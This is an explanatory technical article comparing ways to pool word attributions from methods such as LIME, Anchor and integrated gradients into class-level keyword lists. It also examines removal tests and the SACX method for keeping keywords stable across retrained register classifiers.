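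*EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* sorts words into two collections according to whether their attribution for "machine-written" is positive or negative. The pooled score depends on how often a word appears in each collection. This method discards the size of the attributions, so an attribution of 0.01 counts as much as one of 0.9.

### The square root of the sum

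Ribeiro and colleagues proposed the oldest of the formulas compared here, in the LIME paper. They score a word by the square root of its summed absolute attributions:

I(w) = √(Σₓ |a(w, x)|)

To describe one class, van der Linden and colleagues restrict the sum to texts that the classifier assigns to that class. In an example class of customer complaints, "the" occurs in 100 texts with an attribution of 0.02 each, "refund" in 20 texts with 0.40 each, and "kumquat" in one text with 0.90. The last two columns give the results of the GALE formulas explained below.

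| Word | Texts | Attribution per text | Sum | Square root | Average | Homogeneity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0 |
| refund | 20 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 2.83 | 0.40 | 2.83 |
| kumquat | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The square root does not change the ranking, since a larger sum always has a larger root. It only narrows the gaps between scores, which matters when a later step adds up or compares the scores of different words.

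Van der Linden and colleagues identify two assumptions behind the formula. The first is that a larger attribution means a larger effect, even across different texts. The second is that more frequent words have more effect. "The" outranks "kumquat" only because of the second assumption. If "the" occurred in 500 texts, its sum would be 10, and it would outrank "refund" as well.

Letting frequency affect the score can be reasonable because a sum, unlike an average, estimates how much a word contributes over the whole collection. *TopEx* (2023) allows for both by multiplying the sum of absolute attributions by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the plain sum, and a weight of one over the word's frequency gives the average per occurrence. The sum is the better starting point for a developer who wants to know what drives most predictions, provided it isn't mostly accumulated noise.

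### Using word scores to choose examples

Ribeiro and colleagues did not intend their word scores as a class description. They used them to choose a few texts whose explanations a person should read, a procedure they call submodular pick. The user sets a budget, say ten texts. Each possible selection V of texts has a coverage, which is the total score of all words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

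c(V) = Σ I(w) over all words w with a non-zero attribution in at least one text of V

A word counts once, however many of the chosen texts contain it, so a second text with the same words adds nothing. Finding the best selection is computationally infeasible for large collections, so the procedure adds one text at a time, always choosing the one that increases coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that a text adds less the more texts are already selected. This guarantees that the procedure reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

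Suppose text A contains "the" and "refund", text B contains "the" and "kumquat", and text C contains only "refund". Text A covers 1.41 + 2.83 = 4.24, more than either of the others, so the procedure picks it first. Text B would then add 0.95 for "kumquat" and text C would add nothing, so the procedure picks B second. Without the square root, "refund" would count nearly nine times as much as "kumquat" instead of three times, and the procedure would be less likely to choose texts for their rarer words.

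Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure with their classifier of atheism and Christianity posts and a second one, trained without many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of websites (57.3% against 69.0%). In each condition, 100 online workers saw six-word explanations of six posts and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Most chose correctly even when the posts were random, and considerably more did when submodular pick selected the posts.

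In another experiment, workers read ten explanations per round and crossed out words they thought the classifier should not use. After three rounds of deleting words and retraining, classifiers from the submodular pick condition did better on the websites than those from the random condition. Workers removed 200 words on average in the submodular pick condition and 157 in the random condition.

These results support the choice of examples more than the word scores. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that the experiments compared this choice only with random selection, and that nobody had tested whether high-scoring words influence the classifier more than others.

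### Averages and homogeneity weights

GALE offers two replacements for the square root. The simpler one divides the sum by the number of texts in which the word has a non-zero attribution:

average(w) = Σₓ |a(w, x)| / number of texts x with a(w, x) ≠ 0

This removes the advantage of common words, and "the" drops to 0.02, but it introduces the assumption that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. Van der Linden and colleagues note that this fails for a word that matters a lot in one class but has little effect in others, because the texts from those other classes lower its average. The average also ignores how common a word is, so "kumquat" ranks first because of a single text.

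Rönnqvist and colleagues had this problem with averaged integrated gradients scores. Before filtering, the ten highest-scoring words for web pages that describe or inform included "lollies", "verdant" and "forebears". To remove such words, they retrain the classifier many times and keep only the high-scoring words that recur.

The second replacement uses the other classes to decide whether a frequent word deserves its score. Let T(w, c) be the sum of the absolute attributions of w in texts classified as c. The first step calculates how the word's square-root scores are spread over the classes:

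p(c) = √T(w, c) / Σ over all classes k of √T(w, k)

The spread is then summarised by its Shannon entropy, H(w) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), which is zero if all of the word's importance lies in one class and highest if every class has an equal share. The entropy gives a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the square-root score:

score(w, c) = [1 − (H(w) − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)] × √T(w, c)

H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. The assumption is that evidence for a class should be specific to it. If "the" also totals 2.0 in a second class, its shares are 0.5 and 0.5, which give the highest possible entropy for two classes, so its weight and score are 0. "Refund" and "kumquat" never occur in the second class, so their entropy is 0 and they keep their full scores. "Kumquat" still ranks below "refund" because its square-root score is low.

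This weighting is severe with two classes. If H_max comes from an evenly split word, a word with a sum of 2.0 in one class and 1.0 in the other has shares of about 0.59 and 0.41 and keeps only 2% of its score. A word with nine times as much attribution in one class as in the other keeps only 19%. The weighting is milder with twenty classes. A word that is equally important in two of them and absent from the rest keeps 77% of its score if H_max comes from a word spread evenly over all twenty. That suits topic classification, where "orbit" can reasonably count for both space and physics.

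### Counting anchors

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2024) pool the results of Anchor in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*. They test one word at a time while a language model replaces other words, so each occurrence of a word either passes as an anchor or does not. In a text whose prediction is hard to change, even "the" can pass, so the anchors contain noise.

For each class, let A⁺(w) be the number of times that w occurs as an anchor and A⁻(w) the number of times that it occurs without being one. The earlier formulas then become:

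square root = √A⁺(w)

average = A⁺(w) / (A⁺(w) + A⁻(w))

The denominator of this average, unlike that of GALE's, includes occurrences in which the word was not an anchor. If GALE's formula were applied literally, it would exclude these occurrences, and every word that was ever an anchor would score 1.

Mor and colleagues add a formula based on a simple model of how the texts of a class might arise. At a position that Anchor has marked, the word comes from a distribution q of true anchor words with probability α. With probability 1 − α the mark is an error, and the word comes from a distribution p of ordinary words. At unmarked positions, the word always comes from p. The pooled score is the q that makes the observed texts most probable:

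q(w) = (1/α) × A⁺(w)/ΣA⁺ − (1/α − 1) × A⁻(w)/ΣA⁻

The sums run over all words in the class. The experiments use α = 0.5, for which q is twice the word's share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchors. Suppose the complaints contain 50 anchors and 400 non-anchors in total:

| Word | As anchor | Not as anchor | Square root | Average | q for α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5 | 95 | 2.24 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
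| refund | 15 | 5 | 3.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| kumquat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |

A probability can't be negative, so Mor and colleagues smooth the values without changing their order. "Refund" scores highest. "Kumquat" scores low because it is only one anchor out of 50, and "the" scores lowest because it makes up a larger share of the non-anchors than of the anchors.

When α = 1, meaning that every mark is correct, the second term disappears and the method gives the same ranking as the square root formula. A smaller α subtracts more for frequent words that are rarely anchors.

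Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025), in *Extending XReason*, do not use scores. Their tool uses logical reasoning to find a minimal set of features that determines a prediction. It describes a class by the union of these sets over all training examples that the model assigns to it, and gives a typical range of values for each feature. They tested it on network traffic with 18 features, few enough for a union to stay readable. In a text classifier, a word would enter the union if it appeared in the minimal set for a single text, and the description of a complaints class would list "refund" alongside "the" and rare words such as "kumquat", without ranking them.

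### Two versions of the removal test

To compare pooling formulas, researchers delete high-ranking words from the texts and measure how far the predicted probability falls. The usual measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Van der Linden and colleagues adapted it from a test for explanations of single texts:

AOPC_global = 1/(K + 1) × average over texts x of Σₖ [f(x) − f(xₖ)], for k from 0 to K

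Here f is the probability of the class predicted for the original text, and xₖ is the text without the k words in it that have the highest pooled scores. The removed words can differ from text to text, so this can be called per-text removal. A good ranking produces a large total drop in f, most of it from removing the first few words.

Mor and colleagues use the same kind of sum but take a fixed list of the top k words for a class. At step i, they delete every occurrence of the first i listed words from the texts of that class. We can call this list removal. Texts that contain none of these words don't change.

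The two tests can disagree about the same formula. Suppose the complaints class has exactly 100 texts, all of which contain "the". Twenty also contain "refund", and one other text contains "kumquat". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that deleting a word lowers the probability by exactly its attribution. The average drop after the first deletion is then:

| Pooling formula | Ranking | Per-text removal | List removal |
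|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | refund, the, kumquat | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| Average | kumquat, refund, the | 0.105 | 0.009 |
| Homogeneity-weighted | refund, kumquat, the | 0.105 | 0.080 |

The average ties for first place under per-text removal and comes last by a wide margin under list removal. Per-text removal takes the next-best word from each of the 99 texts without "kumquat", so ranking a rare word first does not hurt the result. With list removal, "kumquat" takes the only place on the list, which leaves those 99 texts unchanged. List removal is the more relevant test because a class description is a short list that people read.

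AOPC values also depend on the classifier. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2024) shows this with two linear models of four features, each with perfectly correct attributions. The model with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 reaches an AOPC of 0.75, while the one with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 reaches 0.90, only because it relies more heavily on one feature. For trained classifiers on short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable value was around 0.3 for one and 0.8 for another, so an AOPC of 0.25 could be excellent for the first and poor for the second.

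Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each AOPC value between the lowest and highest values that any deletion order could produce. The rescaling considerably changed the ranking of classifiers but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within one classifier. Comparing pooling formulas on a single classifier is therefore probably safe, though Edin and colleagues did not test pooling. Comparing an AOPC value from GALE with one from Mor and colleagues would be meaningless.

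They also list older objections to removal tests. Texts with missing words differ from the training data, so part of the drop may come from their oddness. Deleting words and watching the output is also a way of attributing importance, so the tests may favour methods that work similarly, such as LIME.

### Results that seem to conflict

Van der Linden and colleagues ran their test on two classifiers of types that predate BERT. One labelled 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews as positive or negative, with 85% accuracy. The other sorted the roughly 20,000 posts of the 20 Newsgroups collection into twenty topics, with about 75% accuracy. They pooled LIME attributions and deleted up to 20 words per sentence and 50 per post.

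The square-root score barely beat deleting words at random on either task. Its curve started no more steeply than the random one, so the words it ranked highest affected the predictions no more than average. Averaging and homogeneity weighting both did clearly better. Averaging was slightly ahead for sentiment, while homogeneity weighting was ahead by more for the newsgroups. Van der Linden and colleagues think the number of classes explains this difference. With two classes, an attribution against one is an attribution for the other, but with twenty, a LIME explanation of the predicted class gives no information about the other nineteen. They also plotted the top ten words for eight newsgroups. The square-root lists mixed topical words with punctuation and common words, while homogeneity weighting produced distinct groups of topical words for most classes.

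Mor and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested DeBERTa, an encoder from 2020, on two collections of tweets and two of Amazon reviews. The tweets were about the coronavirus and the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. The reviews were of toys and household goods, and the classifier sorted them into spam and non-spam. With lists of 20 words, the average did worst of the formulas they compared. The square root and homogeneity weighting did about as well as their own probability model, though its curve consistently rose fastest at the start. BERT and a simple logistic regression gave similar results.

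Several differences between the experiments probably contribute to the conflict:

- Attribution method. LIME can give every word a small weight, and for common words these add up. Anchor has a threshold, so most occurrences of "the" count as zero and the square root has less noise to accumulate. Mor and colleagues also found that a word was usually an anchor in at most one class. Its entropy is then close to zero, so homogeneity weighting leaves the square-root score almost unchanged.
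- Words removed. GALE deletes the best-ranked words that each text happens to contain, which hides the average's preference for rare words. Mor and colleagues delete only the 20 listed words, which exposes it. GALE's test also uses one ranking for all classes together, so words that are common everywhere can rise to the top, while Mor and colleagues make a separate list for each class.
- Data. Mor and colleagues kept only documents of up to 200 characters and pooled between 3,000 and 12,500 of them per collection. A short text is unlikely to contain any particular rare word, so a list of rare words leaves most texts untouched.

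Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown. The complaints example shows that changing only the test can reverse the order of two formulas. In both experiments, homogeneity weighting was never among the worst formulas, and a plain average needed some way to limit the influence of rare words.

*EMMM* gives some further support for the role of rare words in list removal. In this test with Faith-SHAP, a relative of SHAP, the drops were smaller for texts classified as human-written than for those classified as machine-written. The paper attributes this to people varying their language more, so that any 20 listed words occur in fewer of their texts.

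For positive household reviews, the word list produced by the average includes "castle", "boys", "visited", "wars" and "kumar". The square root gives "great", "love", "best" and "good", but also "and", "my" and "I". The probability model gives "great", "love", "best", "excellent" and "perfect". In the coronavirus tweets, the square root ranks "corona" among the top 20 words for positive sentiment, while the probability model ranks it 752nd.

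Mor and colleagues consider their lists more useful than the ones the square root produces, but admit that the removal test doesn't capture the difference. The case for their formula over the square root therefore rests mostly on how the lists look, although appending sentences built around listed words to other texts did mislead the classifier. A list without function words is more pleasant to read, but a classifier may use function words. Their list for the negative class of toy reviews starts with "not" and "but", which a filter for common words would have removed.

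### The cost of pooling

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took just under three seconds on a laptop to produce one LIME explanation for a large random forest. At that rate, 10,000 texts would take about eight hours. The published Anchor software was slower, taking almost two days for 10,000 documents. Mor and colleagues first reduced this to a little over an hour by improving the code.

They then used the fact that a user only wants the top 20 words. Their program goes through the documents one by one and keeps a provisional list, which the user can read at any time. Before testing a word, it calculates the score the word would reach if all its remaining occurrences were anchors. Suppose a word has been an anchor twice and occurs three more times. Its square-root score cannot exceed √5, so if the last word on the list already has √9, the program doesn't need to test the word again. This check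 alone saved 30 to 40% of the running time.

Other savings come from running Anchor less carefully. Errors in single texts matter less when the goal is a total over many texts, so each text can do with fewer samples:

- Lowering the required statistical confidence made the computation faster and, in most cases, the lists better.
- Choosing replacement words from 50 candidates instead of 500 also saved time and consistently improved the lists.
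- Applying a lower threshold to words that had often been anchors before saved time but harmed quality the most.

The program also skips common function words and words that occur fewer than five times. Together, these measures made the computation up to 30 times faster, cutting it from hours to minutes. The faster versions shared around 80% of their words with the full computation, or about 16 out of 20. Removal scores got slightly worse in most collections but improved for negative coronavirus tweets.

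Gradient-based methods need such shortcuts less. IG scores all the words of a text at once, while Anchor has to test each word with many altered copies of the text. The provisional list would still help with IG, but the upper bound would not apply directly, because an IG attribution has no fixed maximum.

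## How can class keywords be kept stable when the classifier is retrained?

A word list made with any of these pooling formulas describes one trained classifier. Retraining the classifier can change the list even when the test results stay the same. To find keywords that stay stable across retraining, Rönnqvist and colleagues trained a classifier 100 times and kept only the high-scoring words that recurred. They called this method Stable Attribution Class Explanation (SACX).

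### Why retraining changes a classifier

When developers fine-tune an encoder, the classification layer starts from random weights and the training program shuffles the examples. Rönnqvist and colleagues cite *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020), which describes training BERT repeatedly on a text inference task. The copies performed consistently on the standard test set, but these two sources of randomness were enough to make them differ significantly on a related task that measured how well they generalised.

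Copies of the classifier with the same test score can therefore have learned different things, and a good attribution method should give them different attributions. IG always returns the same attributions for a given classifier, text, reference input and number of steps, so if a word's score in a text changes after retraining, the classifier has changed.

SACX treats such changes as noise. This fits the goal Rönnqvist and colleagues set, which is to describe what a type of classifier usually learns from a collection of texts, but it is less suited to describing the particular trained classifier that a company is about to deploy.

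### From 100 training runs to one list

Rönnqvist and colleagues used 38,760 texts from the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), a collection of nearly 50,000 texts sampled from the English-language web. A register is a kind of text that belongs to a particular situation, such as a recipe or a forum discussion. CORE has eight main registers: narrative, opinion, how-to, interactive discussion, informational description, informational persuasion, lyrical and spoken. Some texts have several labels, so the classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each register. It is based on the smaller "base" version of XLM-R, a multilingual encoder.

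The procedure has seven steps, and the first five make up one run:

1. Split the texts at random, with about two thirds for training and one third for validation. Each register keeps its share of the texts in both parts.
2. Give XLM-R a new random classification layer and train the whole network.
3. Classify the validation texts and compute IG attributions for each register with a predicted probability above 0.7. The reference input consists of one placeholder token, repeated to the length of the text.
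4. Turn the attributions into word scores by summing over each embedding, dividing by the text's L2 norm and taking the highest score among a word's fragments.
5. Keep the 20 highest-scoring words of each true positive.
6. After 100 runs, average each word's scores for each register and rank the words.
7. Delete words that were candidates in fewer than 70 runs. Rare words, with a minimum of five texts, and strings without letters also go.

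The share of runs in step 7 is the selection frequency. The whole procedure trains 100 networks and classifies about 1.3 million texts, so it requires far more computation than pooling the attributions of a single classifier.

The paper does not specify whether the average in step 6 covers every true positive that contains a word or only those in which the word reached the top 20. The choice can change the result a lot. If a word scores 0.5 in ten texts, where it makes the top 20, and 0.02 in ninety others, where it does not, its average is 0.5 over the ten texts and 0.068 over all hundred.

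The word "to" has a score of 0.24 on the how-to list, which suggests that the average covers only the places where a word stood out. After division by the L2 norm, the squared token scores of a text add up to 1. If "to" occurred twelve times in a text and scored 0.24 each time, its squares would add up to about 0.7, leaving only 0.3 for all other tokens, including "how" and "recipe". An average of 0.24 is much easier to reach if weaker occurrences are left out. If they are, the pooled score measures how strongly a word counts when it matters, and omits the texts in which it had no effect or counted against the register.

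### How much of the unfiltered list is noise

The clearest example is informational description, the register on which the classifier's F1 score varied least between runs. The top ten words in its unfiltered list, including "lollies" and "verdant", had average scores between 0.79 and 0.93. Nine of them were each candidates in only one run, and the tenth, "colin", in three. A normalised score of 0.79 means one token accounts for 62% of the sum of squares in its text, so these words come from rare texts in which one token outweighed all the others.

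The first word to pass the filter was "abstract", which ranked 45th. Its score was only 0.56, but it was a candidate in 98 runs. To collect 100 stable words for a register, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average, with a range from 1,775 for the best register to 67,859 for the worst.

Among tens of thousands of candidates, a few individual scores will be extreme by chance. This is the problem that "kumquat" illustrated for plain averages, on a much larger scale. Filtering by selection frequency solves it well, even though it ignores the size of the scores, because the same word rarely gets an extreme score by chance in 70 runs.

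Rönnqvist and colleagues also used the same 100 splits to train a linear support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier that gives each word one fixed weight per register. The SVM was slightly less accurate than XLM-R, with an average F1 score of 65.0% against 68.4%, but its keywords were more consistent. The top 100 filtered words had a mean selection frequency of 92% for the SVM and 74% for XLM-R.

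They conclude that IG attributions are inconsistent across runs and need filtering. The ranks above show that a filter is needed, but the comparison with the SVM does not show that IG is the cause. Training a linear SVM has a single best solution, so the result depends only on the choice of texts, not on random starting weights. The selection rules also differed. Each SVM run contributed the 1,000 best words per register, taken directly from the weights, while an XLM-R candidate had to appear in a validation text that the model classified correctly.

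### What selection frequency depends on

That last requirement means that the selection frequency partly measures how common a word is. Suppose every retrained classifier relies on a word to the same degree. The word still needs a text in the validation set, and each text has a one-in-three chance of landing there. If it occurs in m texts, the share of runs in which at least one of them is available is:

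1 − 0.67ᵐ

This gives 33% for a word in one text, 70% for three texts and 86% for five. SACX also requires a correct prediction with a probability above 0.7. If half of a register's texts meet this requirement, a word has to occur in seven texts to reach 70%, and if only a quarter do, it has to occur in fourteen. The same threshold is therefore stricter for registers that the classifier recognises poorly.

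The threshold is lenient for common words in large registers. A validation set contains about 5,800 narrative texts, and each one correctly classified can contribute 20 words. If appearing among those 20 words in a single text is enough to make a word a candidate for that run, as the description of the method suggests, a word can be selected in 98% of runs without having mattered in many texts.

The missing list for the spoken register probably has a related cause. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, a 2021 preprint by Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, presented the first version of SACX, with a selection threshold of 0.6. The classifier's F1 score for spoken texts averaged 26% with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, almost exactly what would result if half of the runs scored 0% and the other half 54%. A run with an F1 score of zero has no true positives and so produces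 no candidates. If half of the runs failed like this, no word could be selected in more than 50% of runs, which is below the threshold.

Neither version includes the scores of the individual runs, so this remains a guess. An easy change to the method would be to divide by the number of runs with at least one true positive, so that failed runs don't count against every word. The list would then rest on fewer runs, and a developer would need to report how many.

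### Another hundred runs on the same texts

Comparing the two versions of SACX also provides a rough test of the method, since both used 100 runs on the same 38,760 texts. If the keyword lists are stable, the highest-ranked words should be largely the same in both.

Across the classes, the keyword lists in the preprint and the 2022 paper share just under half of their top 15 words. The overlap ranges from 4 words for lyrical texts and informational persuasion to 13 for interactive discussion, where both lists consist mostly of forum vocabulary such as "question", "answer" and "thread". For narrative texts, the preprint ranks "newswire" first with a selection frequency of 100%, but the word is missing from the 2022 paper's top 15. The 2022 paper uses "lollies" as an example of noise in informational description, but in the preprint it is a stable keyword for narrative texts, with a selection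 frequency of 66%.

Some of this difference comes from changed settings. The later version raised the selection threshold from 0.6 to 0.7, which would exclude "lollies", but fewer than a dozen of the missing words had been below 0.7 in the preprint. The classifiers also became better and more consistent, with their average F1 score rising from 65.1% to 68.4% and its standard deviation falling from 6.7 to 1.8 points. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of chance.

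SACX's selection frequency measures how likely a word is to be a candidate again, but the word's position in the list depends on its average score, for which SACX gives no margin of error. A word could be a candidate in every run and still have scores that vary widely. Reporting the spread of each word's score over the 100 runs would show readers which differences in rank they can ignore, and the procedure already produces the scores needed to calculate it.

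### Distinctiveness and coverage

Rönnqvist and colleagues distinguish usefulness from relevance when judging the keyword lists. A keyword is useful if it helps tell the classes apart in the data at hand, and relevant if it reflects a meaningful characteristic of a class that also holds beyond the test set. An unrepresentative data split, for example, can make a keyword useful but not relevant.

They measure usefulness in three ways, using the top 100 keywords of each class:

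- intrinsic distinctiveness = share of a class's keywords that are on no other class's list, averaged over the classes
- coverage = share of a class's keywords that occur in a text of that class, averaged over its texts and then over the classes
- extrinsic distinctiveness = (coverage − cross-coverage) / coverage

Cross-coverage is coverage calculated on texts without the class's label. If an average how-to text contained 10 of the 100 how-to keywords and an average text without that label contained 5, extrinsic distinctiveness for this class would be 0.5. A value of 0 means the keywords are equally common inside and outside the class, and 1 means they never occur outside it.

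The comparison includes a list made without a classifier, for which they averaged the TF-IDF weights of the words over the texts of each class:

| Method | Intrinsic distinctiveness | Extrinsic distinctiveness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACX | 82.57% | 44.27% | 10.08% |
| Linear SVM | 91.43% | 39.94% | 10.53% |
| TF-IDF | 29.86% | 43.92% | 10.37% |

The methods differ clearly only in the first column. TF-IDF often puts the same word on several lists. For example, "love" is among its top 15 words for lyrical, opinion and spoken texts. In the other two columns, the methods differ less than they appear to. Calculated back from the formula, the average number of a class's 100 keywords found in a text from outside the class is 5.6 for SACX, 6.3 for SVM and 5.8 for TF-IDF. For texts in the class, the average is between 10 and 11 for all three methods.

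SACX also had an advantage in this comparison because Rönnqvist and colleagues used the three measures to choose its selection threshold, its probability threshold and the number of words per text. Other settings raised extrinsic distinctiveness to 58.98% or intrinsic distinctiveness to 85.43% but severely reduced coverage, so they chose a compromise. Given this tuning, a lead of 0.35 points over TF-IDF in extrinsic distinctiveness is very weak evidence that SACX is better.

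Intrinsic distinctiveness is also an odd goal for this classifier. "Blog" is on the SACX lists for both narrative and opinion, with nearly the same score. Because the classifier predicts each register separately, the word can be evidence for both. Removing it from one list would raise the distinctiveness score but make the description less accurate.

The three measures test whether a keyword list fits the texts. None of them involves changing a keyword and observing the classifier, so a list could do well on all three without describing the classifier.

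### Names, nouns and clusters

Rönnqvist and colleagues assessed relevance by looking at the kinds of words on the lists. Corpus linguists generally prefer keywords that are content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) over function words such as "or" and "we". SACX produced somewhat fewer function words (12.3%) than the SVM and TF-IDF (both 15.7%), and many more proper nouns (13.8%, compared with 6.3% for the SVM and 1.3% for TF-IDF). The differences between the three distributions were statistically significant.

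They also checked whether the keywords form groups with related meanings. They represented every word in the collection by a 300-number vector from FastText, a separate model trained on web text, which gives words used in similar ways vectors pointing in similar directions. Then they sorted the words into 500 clusters, some tight and some loose. The odds that a keyword came from a tight cluster were 1.25 times as high for SACX as for the other two methods together (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.5). For proper nouns, the odds were 5.85 times as high.

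Rönnqvist and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more specific and coherent keywords, and suggest that XLM-R's ability to learn complex patterns may explain it. The scoring formula may be a simpler explanation. Plain averages give high scores to rare words with strong effects, including many names. Names of sports leagues also have similar vectors, so a list with many of them will look coherent. Because the experiment changed the classifier and the scoring formula together, it cannot show which explanation is correct.

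Having few function words is no advantage where the classifier relies on them, as it seems to do with "to" in how-to texts.

### Reading the narrative and opinion lists

The SACX and SVM lists have the same first word for five of the seven registers: "how", "abstract", "description", "lyrics" and "review". They differ most for narrative texts. These are the ten highest-ranked words for narrative and opinion:

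| Register | SACX | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | bundesliga, afp, nba, ufc, blog, playoffs, nfl, wordpress, flickr, playoff | said, we, according, comments, says, it, last, added, this, lovely |
| Opinion | review, weblog, psalm, feminist, tips, blog, bible, thursday, lgbt, eucharistic | review, allah, truly, and, relationship, blog, jesus, god, seems, bible |

The SVM's narrative list contains the vocabulary of news reporting, such as words for who said what and according to whom. The SACX list includes sports competitions, the news agency AFP and the websites where people post blogs and photos. The news agency Reuters and the footballer Zlatan appear a little further down. Someone who saw only the SACX list might think the classifier recognises narratives by their sports news.

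Narrative is the largest register, with over 14,000 texts not counting those that also have other labels, and many of them must be about subjects other than German football. "Bundesliga" ranks first because it is strong evidence in the texts that mention German football. Verbs such as "said" may contribute more to the register as a whole, through many small attributions that rarely make a text's top 20. The list alone can't show whether they do, because it doesn't include the number of texts each word affected.

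In the opinion list, "review" names a type of opinion text, "psalm", "bible", "eucharistic" and "testament" point to religious writing, and "feminist" and "lgbt" are topics that people argue about. It is unclear why the list also includes the weekdays from Monday to Thursday. Their selection frequencies are 97% or 98%, and "monday" also passed the filter in the preprint, so they are not an accident of a few training runs. The SVM has no weekdays among its top 15 words.

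They may come from the date lines above blog posts, since "weblog", "blog" and "post" are on the same list. Classifiers of this type often process only the beginning of a page. In *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) note that most encoders they tested accept at most 512 tokens, while the median English text in their collection has around 800. Opinion texts in CORE average about 1,570 tokens. If the SACX classifier processed only the openings, titles, dates and menus would have a large influence. This would also explain "navigation" on the how-to list and "contents" and "disclaimer" on the informational description list.

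But news reports also mention weekdays, and many of these reports are narrative texts, so date lines do not fully explain why weekdays count as evidence for "opinion". A developer could test the date-line explanation by deleting the date lines and checking whether the predicted probability of "opinion" falls.

### What SACX removes and what it leaves in

Averaging over 100 classifiers removes keywords that few of them rely on. Suppose 20 of the 100 classifiers learn to rely on the name of a particular website. The name then has a selection frequency of about 20% and drops off the list. If the deployed classifier is one of those 20, the list omits a shortcut that its developer needs to know about.

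For a deployed classifier, it would be better to keep the network fixed and repeatedly draw new samples of texts to explain. This removes words that rank highly because of one unusual text but keeps the words this particular copy relies on. Comparing them with the SACX list would show which are typical of the training procedure. Rönnqvist and colleagues propose a different extension, which uses several retrained classifiers to make explanations of single texts more stable.

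Pooling only true positives also hides the causes of errors. These are often features that two classes share, and they are easiest to find in the misclassified texts. *Machine Learning in Modeling Historical Registers* (Repo, 2026) gives an example from eighteenth-century English. Repo's classifier often mistook proposals for letters, because many proposals of the time took the form of a letter. It mistook others for essays, which share their evaluative language. She used IG to examine both correct and incorrect predictions and found that shared features caused many of the mistakes. A keyword list made only from correctly classified letters might include the same features but would not show that they cause errors.

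Because SACX uses only confident, correct predictions, its keyword lists also describe only clear cases, and many web texts are unclear. According to Henriksson and colleagues, at least three of four annotators agreed on the register of only 69% of the texts in CORE, and up to a quarter of web documents mix several registers. When they removed texts with uncertain labels from their own data, their classifier's F1 score rose by more than 10 points, to over 90%. Such texts may cause some of the variation between retrained classifiers. SACX excludes them from the description when the classifier is unsure or disagrees with the label, but they remain in the training data.

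The most serious limitation is that shortcuts can be stable. All 100 splits come from the same collection, so its quirks appear in nearly every training set. The fifth word on the SACX list for lyrical texts is "lyricsmode", the name of a song lyrics website, which was a candidate in 91 runs. This word identifies the source of the lyrics in the corpus, so relying on it will not help a classifier recognise songs from elsewhere. "Answerer" and "resolved", which have selection frequencies of 98% for interactive discussion, look like standard page text from a question-and-answer site.

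The fact that these words survive the filter is useful to someone looking for shortcuts the classifier uses. But a high selection frequency does not show that a word is relevant. Relevance, as Rönnqvist and colleagues define it, requires a test on texts from another source, and measuring the share of nouns or the tightness of clusters cannot replace that test.

### Later work on registers

Register classifiers have improved since SACX appeared. Henriksson and colleagues' best model distinguishes 25 registers in 16 languages, with an average F1 score of 79%. The SACX classifiers reached 68% with eight registers in English. The two figures come from different data and label schemes, but SACX's 2022 keyword lists describe an older and simpler system.

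The newer classifiers also allow comparisons between languages, which Rönnqvist and colleagues named as a next step. When Henriksson and colleagues tested their models on languages left out of the register training, performance dropped by an average of 7%. They take this to mean that registers share many features across languages but also have features specific to individual languages. The drop alone is not enough to identify the words or constructions involved, but class descriptions could help.

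Keyword lists in two languages are hard to compare because hardly any of the words match. Hellstrom, Skantsi and colleagues (2025), in *From keywords to key embeddings*, compared keywords from French and Swedish web pages by representing them as FastText vectors and clustering them. The same clusters appeared in the same registers in both languages, some based on topic and others on the function of the words. Narrative blogs differed somewhat, and grammatical differences, such as adjective position, explained some of the other variation. The clusters describe the registers in the texts. To learn whether a multilingual classifier uses the shared clusters, researchers would have to pool its attributions in each language and compare them.

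Other register studies still don't use a classifier. *Utilizing Text Dispersion Keyness on Turkish web registers* compares informational description and opinion using a statistic based on how many texts a word occurs in. It finds notable linguistic variation within each register, which a single list per class would not show.

Repo applied SACX itself in a study of long historical documents. She trained encoders on American texts from 1760 to 1799 with hand-assigned registers, then used them to label books from *Eighteenth Century Collections Online*, a database of over 200,000 texts. One of the encoders was pretrained on that database, which helps with the old vocabulary. She split each document into five equal parts and compared the predictions and SACX keywords across the parts.

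Predictions were most reliable for the beginnings of documents, and the middle sections were considerably harder to classify. The keywords were more stable than the predictions. In letters, for example, words that address or involve the reader and words that convey information remained important throughout the text. This is relevant to the suspicion that class descriptions mostly reflect the openings of texts, because at least some of the evidence in these documents appears throughout.

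The selection of texts probably made the keywords look steadier than they are. To have enough material, Repo added database texts without hand-assigned registers, choosing those where the classifier predicted the same register for every part. A letter whose middle section no longer resembles a letter would rarely be chosen, so the sample favours texts with consistent vocabulary. The added texts' labels also come from a classifier, so for them a "true positive" means that the models' predictions agree.

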